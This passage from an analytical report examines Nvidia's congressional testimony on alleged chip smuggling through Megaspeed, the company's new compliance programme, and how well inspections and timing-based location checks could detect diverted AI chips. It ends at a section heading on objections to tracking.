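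House Democrats are pursuing the matter separately. On 19 November Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had let Nvidia "interfere with enforcement activity", and requested answers and documents by 1 December. Members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas on their own, so Lutnick could ignore the letter without legal consequences.

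House Democrats are also asking whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, influenced his decisions on chip exports. The senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees have opened a separate investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

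A Commerce spokesperson said that Lutnick looks forward to "clearing the air". He could do much of that by saying when other departments first proposed listing Megaspeed, when Trump first approved a crackdown, and when Commerce's agents stopped work on the case. Senators could check each date against documents. Lutnick may know less about who told the agents to clear their contacts with Nvidia through Kessler, and the committee has not announced an interview with Kessler.

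## How Nvidia has answered officials and senators

In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told senators under oath that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia has said throughout that it obeyed the law, but it has been much less consistent about when and why it cut off Megaspeed and who ran its compliance work.

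### The 2025 denials

Huang made these denials while Nvidia was seeking licences to sell chips to China. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told reporters, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). He added that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would put one in a pocket or backpack. In another remark that year, he said Nvidia's customers knew diversion was not allowed and wanted to keep buying, so "they monitor themselves very carefully".

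A rack's two-ton weight is a poor safeguard against smugglers who use freight companies, as the defendants in the criminal cases allegedly did, because a company that can deliver a rack to Malaysia can also deliver it to Shenzhen.

The argument that data centre operators will monitor themselves is better, because an operator that loses access to Nvidia's chips may lose its business. But that risk gives an operator as much reason to hide diversion as to prevent it. In the Supermicro case, the buyer allegedly sent servers to China and then showed auditors non-working copies.

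Bloomberg reported the denial on 17 May 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of Supermicro servers went to China between late April and mid-May that year. Huang may not have known about these shipments, since the alleged smugglers were also deceiving Supermicro's compliance team.

Huang said much the same in November, when the claim was harder to defend. Bloomberg's second report is dated 20 November 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the Florida arrests, though he may have spoken before the announcement. Nvidia says it had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then. Its staff had also known since early 2024 that someone had tried to buy servers in the name of a Thai company they could not verify. Huang may have meant only that Nvidia's inspectors had found nothing missing, which is a much narrower claim than the one he made.

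### The senators' letters

On 23 March 2026, four days after the Justice Department announced the Supermicro charges, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked him to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled US officials and influenced their decision to grant Nvidia licences for China.

Officials would have had to rely on Huang's remarks to reporters, and they had little reason to. Commerce had opened its Megaspeed case in 2024, and its agents had detained a shipment of smuggled GPUs in Atlanta in February 2025, so it already had better evidence of diversion. The senators' suspicion would be more serious if Nvidia had repeated the denial in a licence application, because the EAR forbid false statements to BIS.

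Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and its audit committee chair, Brooke Seawell, on 1 June. In the letter, which the Banking Committee published, she complained that Nvidia still listed Supermicro as a partner after prosecutors had charged Supermicro's co-founder. She also cited reports from May that US officials suspected smugglers of getting Nvidia chips to Alibaba through the Thai company OBON.

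Warren asked four questions and wanted answers by 18 June. Nvidia's public statements since then bear on all of them but answer none fully.

| Warren's question | What Nvidia or Huang had said by early December |
|---|---|
| Is the diversion of billions of dollars' worth of products a material legal risk? | The annual report warned in February that violations could bring fines, criminal sanctions and bans on doing business |
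| Did the audit committee evaluate customer checks after the Supermicro charges? | The board created a separate committee on export controls in November |
| Has it had the compliance programme independently evaluated? | The new committee will hire outside experts |
| What records did it receive to support the claim of "no evidence"? | Huang would not tell House members whether he stood by the claim |

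None of this shows that Nvidia's directors examined its customer checks between March and the middle of November. They may have done so privately, since boards rarely publish such reviews. But the first public step came eight months after the charges, when Huang had already resigned.

### What Huang and Teter told the House

Evertiq's *Nvidia sets up board committee for national security and export controls* (2026) reports that Huang resigned less than a week before 17 November, amid a scandal over his affair with Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation), and that Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over. The board reinstated him on 23 November, before an independent panel had finished investigating reports that foreign intelligence had targeted him.

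On 1 December members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China questioned Jensen Huang under oath for about 11 hours. He said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by its Republican majority. When members asked several times whether he stood by his 2025 denial, he declined to answer and pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures.

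Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, also said that Huang had changed his position. He then asked why the government "did not tell Nvidia about its national security concerns" (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

According to the majority's summary, Huang did not know or could not recall basic facts about Megaspeed, including how many chips Nvidia had sold it, whether it had subsidiaries, what due diligence Nvidia had done and why the sales had stopped. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", or about one every two and a half minutes.

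The count makes Huang look somewhat worse than it should, because members also asked about his private life and his security clearance, and the head of a company with more than $200 billion in annual sales can't know every customer's account. But Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia and a main subject of the interview, for which he had 27 days to prepare. He also vouched for procedures that he could not describe in Megaspeed's case, the most important one.

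Huang repeatedly said that Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer due diligence. Teter gave his own interview the next day. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said afterwards that Teter's statements "absolutely" contradicted Huang's. Meeks said that Teter denied being in charge of compliance and instead described a group of about 52 people. Meeks concluded that nobody was really in charge.

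If those 52 people were Nvidia's whole export compliance staff, each covered about $4 billion in annual sales. Most of Nvidia's revenue comes from a few large customers, so the ratio exaggerates the workload. A team that size could investigate a customer as big as Megaspeed, as long as someone had clear authority to refuse the sale.

In its replies, Nvidia said that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's and that he had answered questions about the compliance programme, but it did not address the alleged contradiction.

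| Subject | Huang's account | Teter's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran export compliance | Teter | Not really Teter, according to Meeks |
| When Nvidia blocked Megaspeed | June 2025, the date that Nvidia's spokespeople also give | October 2025, according to the House majority |
| Why it blocked Megaspeed | Did not know on 1 December; on 3 December, said that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to show inspectors some boxes | Bad publicity, according to a person familiar with his call to a White House official |

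Both dates may be right. Nvidia's staff could have put Megaspeed on the block list in June, as the government's chronology says, and Teter could have ordered a wider block in October that included Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix. The New York Times published its first investigation of Megaspeed that same month, October 2025, which would fit the explanation about bad publicity.

Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told server makers about its sales block, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The summary doesn't make clear whether he meant the block on Megaspeed or a more recent one on companies associated with Alice Huang. If he meant the one on Megaspeed, server makers may have supplied the company without knowing about the block, which would help explain how it imported 17,544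 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025.

Most of Megaspeed's known imports came from the server maker Aivres, so this would be a serious gap in Nvidia's checks, and Nvidia could have closed it by sending an email.

Teter also said that in 2025 he might not have suspected smuggling if up to 50 Blackwell chips could not be located. For a customer with tens of thousands of chips, a gap of 50 could be a counting error. But one shipment in the Florida case was just 50 H200s. A company that ignores every gap of this size could miss a smuggler who takes a few servers at a time, so it matters whether Nvidia at least recorded the discrepancies and looked for a pattern.

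### The Senate hearing

Two days after his House interview, Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. Tim Scott, its Republican chairman, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Warren said the main questions were how Huang had put profits ahead of national security and "why our government let him do that".

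Huang acknowledged the smuggling almost at once, telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a customer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". Nvidia's customer is usually a server maker, so this may not cover the company that later buys the server. The quoted word "believed" is also narrower than the EAR's definition of knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability. Huang's statement could therefore be true even if Nvidia had supplied a server maker while strongly suspecting one of that company's buyers of diverting chips.

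Huang described a global compliance team that evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and looks for red flags. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to users linked to China's military, Huang said, "That's precisely one of the challenges, because obviously they're not my customers."

He was right about many data-centre tenants, whom Nvidia never meets. But the companies renting out the chips are often official Nvidia partners, as Megaspeed was, and Nvidia can require them to disclose their tenants as a condition of that status. The November rule on remote access gives Nvidia a legal reason to ask.

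Huang told Senator Mike Rounds that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because of concerns that arose during inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. He said it seemed that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

If Nvidia's staff got that impression by June 2025, Nvidia left out something important in October 2025, when its spokesman said that visits to Megaspeed had found no evidence of diversion. An inspection can hardly support that conclusion if the customer discourages staff from opening some of the boxes. Huang had also been unable, two days earlier, to explain why the sales ended, although he may have asked his staff in the meantime.

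A reluctant customer is also a red flag. Nvidia would have been right to stop its own sales, but its suspicion would have made any later supply to that customer through server makers harder to defend.

Warren accused Huang of lying about diversion. He replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. His reply addressed only part of her accusation, because in 2025 he had denied that there was evidence of diversion by anyone. To show that he lied, Warren would need to establish what Huang's staff had told him before each denial.

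Huang's position on Megaspeed had softened slightly that week. On Tuesday he testified that the company "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". On Thursday he said only that he had not believed it was diverting chips. Bourg (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties*, called this perhaps the most significant change in his testimony. The difference is small because he had already qualified the first statement, but the past tense leaves open the possibility that he had since changed his mind.

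Warren also asked whether Nvidia had accurately described the risk of Chinese military access in its licence applications. Huang said the company had argued that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. The military could still use the technology without depending on it, though Huang had told the House that he was not aware of it using Nvidia's chips. WireScreen's search of Chinese military and government procurement records, published in 2026, had found hundreds that named specific AI chips.

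Senator Katie Britt pressed Huang about affiliates of restricted customers, and he said that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed. Nvidia had learned of some of them from recent news reports. Journalists had found several of Megaspeed's connections in records that Nvidia could also have searched.

Senator Pete Ricketts told Huang that he did not believe a word Huang said, and he called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. The committee may become more demanding in January, when Warren is due to take over as chair.

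On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The statement helps Nvidia, but Newsweek did not name the official, and the department is still investigating Megaspeed.

### What the oath adds

Knowingly lying to Congress under oath is a crime, so an oath adds the most credibility to statements that documents could disprove. Huang's story about the boxes is such a statement, because Nvidia's inspectors should have written reports that could be checked against it. An oath adds much less to "It is my belief" or "I do not recall", because a prosecutor would have to prove what he believed or remembered.

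His admission that smuggling happens is credible partly because it was awkward for him. But he told the House that he had read reports of smuggling, and he did not claim to have seen any himself. His testimony adds little to the evidence in the court files and the Shanghai loan documents that chips reached China, but it is stronger evidence that Nvidia no longer defends its earlier denials.

Lawmakers' descriptions of closed interviews call for more caution than a transcript would. Meeks said Teter had testified that Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang for a job at Nvidia. In the majority's summary of the same interview, she approached a group of Nvidia employees. Both accounts may be accurate, but they give different impressions of the chief executive's role.

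Nvidia's dated records would settle more than further questioning could. Its block list would show when it added Megaspeed, and its emails would show whether it told the server makers. Scott has demanded that Nvidia preserve its records, but some may already be gone because, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's guide to Huang's transcript, he routinely deletes his messages.

### The new compliance programme

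Nvidia announced most of its reforms between Huang's resignation and his testimony. On 17 November the board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, chaired by director Suzanne Nora Johnson. Nvidia said the committee would meet at least quarterly and hire independent experts, and that the existing trade compliance and national security teams would report directly to it as well as to the chief executive.

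On 30 November Nvidia announced two new senior roles and a change to an existing one. It is looking for its first chief compliance officer, who will oversee compliance across the company. A new vice president for global intelligence will lead a team with experience in government. The chief security officer will now report directly to Huang.

Nvidia twice changed who would supervise the compliance chief. On 17 November, the compliance chief was to report to Kress, the interim chief executive. On 23 November, when the board reinstated Huang, the company named its corporate governance committee instead. A week later, it said the compliance chief would report to Huang and the board. All three post-holders will report to Huang, and Nvidia did not explain why when Reuters asked, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026).

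Adrian Balfour, who chairs the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that compliance officers normally report to both the chief executive and the board. He said the key issue is which of them can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. This is particularly important at Nvidia because one of the customers in question was run by someone close to Huang.

The trade compliance team's direct line to the board's new committee is therefore probably a better safeguard than the new title. If Nvidia keeps that arrangement, employees who doubt a customer can take their concerns to directors without going through Huang.

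Under the main new check on customers, cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, often called neoclouds, will have to use Fleet Intelligence if they are outside the United States. This tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. By comparison, Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000.

The requirement leaves out several of the sellers and buyers in the known cases. EarthMade was a reseller and Aivres is a server maker, both in California, so neither fits the description of a foreign cloud company. RiCloud AI rents out chips from San Jose but has a Chinese parent, so whether it is covered depends on whether Nvidia defines "non-US" by address or by ownership. Huang also warned senators that not all customers or countries would accept the tool. If Nvidia means to require the tool,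 it will have to turn down customers that refuse it.

Other parts of the programme are less new. Nvidia says it will "continue" to check customers' sites after shipment, which it was already doing when it misjudged or undercounted Megaspeed's chips. It also promises to follow the Commerce Department's rule on remote access, which it is legally required to do.

A compliance specialist told Bloomberg Technology that Nvidia should have taken these measures a decade ago, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia's compliance changes came too late, interview guest says*. That overstates the delay, since the controls on advanced AI chips began only in October 2022. But by early 2024 Nvidia had caught a false Thai buyer trying to order hundreds of restricted servers, and it did not create a post to lead its compliance work until late 2026. The same specialist wanted Commerce to be better equipped to inspect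 big buyers without warning.

### Testing Nvidia's defence

Together, Nvidia's arguments make a fairly strong defence. The company sells to established server makers and follows the licence rules. Smugglers obtain the machines later, from businesses that Nvidia does not deal with, and must then run them without its help. The government can seize records and shipments, but it never told Nvidia to stop supplying Megaspeed, and Nvidia says it stopped anyway. The company wants to sell only older products in China, and only with the government's permission.

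At the hearing, Huang argued that older generations of American chips should be allowed to compete abroad. Whatever its merits, that argument is about licensed sales and doesn't answer the charge that Nvidia's checks are weak. Smugglers also deal in newer chips. Epoch AI thinks Blackwell chips made up about half of the smuggling trade in 2025, and the Keelung case in Taiwan involves servers with B300s. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang also told the House that selling Blackwells to China would be good for America, so he thinks Nvidia should be free to sell some chips that US rules still bar.

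Nvidia's argument that it cannot see resales is persuasive for EarthMade, whose suspicious payments were visible only to EarthMade and the banks. It is much weaker for Megaspeed, which Nvidia approved as a partner and visited repeatedly. In the Thai case, Nvidia's staff also looked into the server maker's buyer and could not verify it. Taiwanese prosecutors say company rules require a visit to any customer that buys more than eight of certain servers. Nvidia can therefore learn a lot about the buyers of large orders when it chooses to, but much less about a dealer who buys a few machines at a time.

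**No support for diverted chips.** Nvidia has said that it provides service and support only for authorised products. This raises smugglers' costs, because large clusters break down often and need replacement parts. But the policy is partly a legal duty, since the EAR forbid companies to service chips they know were exported illegally. Smuggled chips also still have value despite the policy. A Chinese bank accepted hardware that included a restricted GB300 rack as collateral for a loan. The policy deters buyers only if they cannot get repairs elsewhere, and independent shops in China repair restricted Nvidia chips.

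Nvidia says that Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. This is a good defence against the charge that Nvidia defied the government but a weak one against the charge that it ignored red flags, because a seller must act on what it learns for itself. Nvidia had received a fairly strong hint in May 2025, when Commerce investigators asked for its Megaspeed sales records. Scott has asked Commerce for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025, which would at least show whether the department sent one about Megaspeed in that period.

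**Cooperation with officials.** Nvidia gave the government sales figures, inspected data centres when asked and has promised to share more information. But its figures understated Megaspeed's purchases by 50,000 chips, and some of its contacts with officials were not meant to help them.

Teter told the House that in 2025 he learned that Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer and discussed Singapore's investigation of her. He understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, then approached the Commerce Department. Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted this done as a favour to her, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

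Nvidia had said that Teter contacted the department to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. He may have done so, but by his own account he also asked BIS's enforcement officials about their investigation of a customer, and they replied that it would be "highly unusual" for them to discuss it.

Teter's work on licensed H200 sales to China raises a different concern. In early 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent Teter the draft national security conditions for those sales. Teter shared them with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and presented their position on a call between US agencies, at Kessler's request. Agencies often consult companies about draft rules, and Kessler had invited Nvidia's help. But it is unusual to let buyers propose changes, through the seller's lawyer, to conditions meant to restrain those buyers.

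The Chinese companies also asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as intermediaries for the H200s. When House members raised reports that these firms might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Such diversion matters because BIS approves H200 sales to particular buyers. If an approved buyer in Shanghai secretly passes its chips to a weapons laboratory in Beijing, the licence has failed even though the chips never left China.

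## What inspections and location checks can detect

Nvidia's reforms rely on document checks, visits to data centres and software that reports where chips are. The software is meant to fill the largest gap. BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Each would probably have caught some of the diversions that sellers missed, but smugglers had ways around all three methods.

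### Paper checks on buyers and owners

Of these methods, only document checks can stop a sale before the chips leave. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend that exporters search corporate filings for links between a buyer and restricted companies. They rate these searches as moderately effective, but rate checks of export papers lower because smugglers can forge the papers.

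A better check of Megaspeed's documents would probably have delayed Nvidia's approval of the company, which took four days. According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Alice Huang's holding company transferred ownership of Megaspeed to a newly incorporated Singapore entity in November 2023, just before the approval. The transfer came three weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, enough for about 20 H200 servers.

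Nvidia could have withheld its approval until Megaspeed named its backer. The answer might have been Alibaba, which McGuire describes as Megaspeed's anchor customer.

Auditors can also check paperwork after a sale. They could pick chips at random and trace each one through invoices, shipping documents and the records of the data centre that received it. For EarthMade's 27 servers, the documents would have led to Kuala Lumpur and should then have shown delivery to a data centre. If there was no record of that delivery, the auditors would have had a lead within weeks.

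A US auditor usually can't force a Malaysian company to hand over its records, so Avellar and Grunewald think auditing records is mainly useful for checking direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries. Most of the known smuggling happened further down the supply chain.

### What an inspector can learn from a sample

The simplest inspection is to count the servers. A customer who bought 500 servers and no longer has them all can still show an inspector 500 by substituting older machines, borrowing some from another company, or showing the same servers at two sites in different weeks. Checking serial numbers against sales records exposes all three tricks, because the substitutes' numbers won't match.

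Inspectors can check a random sample of servers instead of every one. If a share *p* of the listed servers is missing and inspectors check *n* servers chosen at random from the list, the chance that they find none missing is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a data centre should hold 2,000 servers and a tenth of them have gone to China. An inspector who looks for 30 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of missing the diversion.

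| Share of servers gone | Chance of missing it with 10 checks | With 30 checks | With 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Thirty checks are about as informative at a site with 20,000 servers as at one with 2,000, so an inspector can detect large-scale diversion in a day at almost any data centre.

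Small losses are much harder to find. The 50 missing Blackwell chips that might not have made Teter suspicious would fill about six eight-chip servers. If six of 2,000 servers were missing, an inspector would have to check nearly 800 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap.

The formula also assumes that the inspector has a complete list of the chips. A sample can't include chips missing from the list, such as the 50,000 that Nvidia left out of its figure for Megaspeed.

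BIS doesn't have a complete list either. Avellar and Grunewald note that its licence and export records show how many chips companies have shipped over time, not what is at a site today, and that its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS does require such logs from data centres in one special approval programme, so it could extend that requirement to other large buyers.

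### Why substituted machines defeat the formula

The formula assumes that an inspector always notices when a server is missing. But an inspector who reads a genuine sticker on a non-working copy, like those in the Supermicro case, records the server as present.

If the inspector has a chance *d* of recognising a copy, the chance of missing the diversion becomes (1 − *pd*)^*n*. With a tenth of the servers replaced, 30 checks and a 50% chance of recognising each copy, the risk rises from 4% to 21%. If the inspector can't recognise the copies at all, the risk is 100%, however many servers are checked.

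Even the adjusted formula is too optimistic. It treats each check as an independent chance to notice a copy, but copies made in the same workshop look alike. An inspector who accepts the first copy will probably accept the next 29 too.

Inspectors can detect fake servers by switching the machines on and testing their chips. An advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that it can use to sign a random number supplied by the inspector. This process, called attestation, proves that a particular chip is working and connected. An empty labeled case can't produce the signature. Attestation takes longer than reading labels, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation as confirmation. Testing even a few randomly chosen servers this way would very probably have exposed the alleged copies.

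### Surprise, distance and cost

Inspections work best when the customer has little time to prepare. Arranging thousands of fake servers takes a while, and returning real ones from China takes longer. The voluntary checks that BIS and Nvidia have used give customers more warning than a surprise visit would.

Instead of visiting, BIS could order customers to deliver particular chips to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald rate such requests as highly effective. They add that data centres routinely replace faulty chips, about 0.45% a year in one study of A100s and H100s, so occasional requests would not disrupt them much.

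Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, judged that mail-in inspections fall short on security, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of them. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler might be able to get a chip back within 48 hours. The inspections would still make smuggling harder, because a group asked to mail in many chips would have to move all of them back past two sets of customs officers.

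Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but an operator could replace the live feed with AI-generated video. An auditor can make this harder by telling staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. CSET's researchers also rejected video on security grounds.

Inspectors can also miss diverted chips if they visit only the sites a buyer has declared. Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on the sites that Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. Similarly, if a chip buyer lists eight data centres and sends some of its servers to a ninth, inspectors who visit the eight will find the diversion only if someone knows how many servers should be there.

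The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, nearly twice its 2026 budget. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close its resource gap, and propose that BIS accredit private auditors. No such scheme exists yet. If inspected companies chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have an incentive to be lenient, so BIS would probably have to assign them.

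### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Location software combines attestation with a timer. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends a random number to the chip over the internet. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server times the round trip.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip between the landmark and the chip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 200*t* kilometres, so the chip is within 100*t* kilometres of the landmark. A different computer near the landmark can't produce the chip's signature because it doesn't have the chip's key. It would have to forward the request to the real chip, which would lengthen the round trip.

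Suppose a landmark server in Singapore contacts a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres away. The fastest possible reply would take 3.1 milliseconds, but indirect cable routes and network equipment add delay, so the actual reply might take 8 milliseconds. That would place the chip within 800 kilometres of Singapore. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would need about 20 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

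If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, which includes Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. Network traffic may have slowed the reply or sent it by a roundabout route, so the delay does not show that anybody moved the chip. A slow reply therefore justifies only another test or an inspection, although a fast one can confirm that the chip is near where it should be.

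This is much less precise than GPS. An 800-kilometre circle around Singapore also covers much of Sumatra and part of southern Thailand. But timing is harder to falsify and precise enough to enforce export controls, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for the method from IAPS, a Washington think tank. A second landmark server in Kuala Lumpur could reduce the uncertainty considerably. If it received a reply in one millisecond, the chip would be within 100 kilometres of the city.

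*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that location checks need to be more accurate near restricted countries. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out. This matters because C4ADS found restricted chips going to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, among other countries.

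### How smugglers could evade the timing test

A smuggler can easily make a chip seem further away by delaying its replies, but this achieves little because a chip that is always slow attracts attention. Making a chip seem closer is more useful but harder. If the software estimates distance from typical internet speeds, a smuggler could use a fast private line to make a chip in China appear to be in Southeast Asia.

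The 100*t* rule avoids most of this problem because it uses the speed of light in fibre, not typical internet speeds. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light does in fibre, so a very cautious regulator could use 150*t* instead. That would raise the limit in the Kuala Lumpur example to 1,200 kilometres, which still excludes China. Neither rule helps if the smuggler gains control of the landmark server or extracts the key from the chip.

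Keeping the chip offline is much simpler. A Chinese company can train models on servers with no internet connection, and a landmark server can't locate a chip that never replies. Chips in transit or storage don't reply either. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), quoting Reuters, reports that US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments. These partly fill the gap for chips in transit, but officials have to suspect a shipment before they can choose to track it.

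Missing replies to location checks can still be useful evidence. If a cloud company says that 5,000 chips are running in Johor and 2,000 of them have not replied for a month, an inspector should visit. But honest customers also switch machines off, leave them in warehouses or isolate them for security. If 1% of all chips were silent because they had been smuggled and another 3% were silent for innocent reasons, three out of four silent chips would be false alarms. A large cluster that went silent at once would be much more suspicious than the same number of silent chips scattered among many customers.

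How well the system works therefore depends on whether customers must explain chips that don't respond and whether anyone investigates. It also requires an up-to-date registry of where each chip should be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends making a single body responsible for knowing this, even after a chip changes hands several times.

### The state of Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary version of the timing test for the H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a feature based on the same principle, using its own servers. Nvidia planned to introduce the feature on Blackwell chips first. The prototype shows that the method can work on a real chip, but not how many false alarms it would raise across hundreds of thousands of chips.

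Fleet Intelligence began as optional software. Nvidia would not elaborate to Reuters on whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Customers install the software themselves, so a smuggler could leave it off. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds removes that option for them in principle, provided Nvidia treats a chip that stops reporting as a problem. Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest if it ran the system alone, because it may lose a customer each time it finds a diverted chip. CSET recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the landmark servers.

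The timing method is fairly cheap compared with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top of that range would buy only about 45 H200 servers. The estimates don't appear to include staff to investigate suspicious chips, which could easily be the larger expense.

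CSET calls the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that their shortcomings have had too little attention. Its researchers still think the checks are better value than inspections. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar in any of them, Tavenner reports. That result depends on the simulation's assumptions about smugglers, though it held across a wide range of them. Inspections remain necessary because a suspicious reply to a location check can't show who moved a chip or why.

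### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. The bill would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted them.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the bill would let the Commerce Department choose from several mechanisms, including timing tests and "periodic on-site audits or inventories." Commerce could therefore satisfy the bill without requiring any tracking software. Rehman has no legal background but quotes the committee's text at length.

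Rehman objects to the word "periodic", arguing that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The alleged preparations in the Supermicro case support this objection. But the bill does not rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could require them in its regulations.

Commerce would have a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would also have to require companies to report chips whose location the mechanism cannot confirm. This may be the most valuable provision, because it could cover chips that don't respond as well as those that respond from the wrong place. A registry of every exported chip's location and end user would be optional, although the other checks work much better with one.

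In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the act and two other measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. China's government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, first backed them on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

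| Measure | What it would do | Effect on diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Could reveal chips that have left their declared site |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restrict remote access; let Congress block other licences within 30 days | Covers licensed sales and remote use, not smuggling |
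| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines to China | None directly; it could increase demand for smuggled chips by slowing Chinese production |

Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not passed the package by 5 December, though McGuire expected it to pass by the end of the year. If it does, and the final text keeps the committee's deadline, Commerce will have until about December 2027 to require the first mechanisms. The requirement would apply to chips that companies export or transfer after that, so it would do little about chips already in China.

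### Objections to tracking

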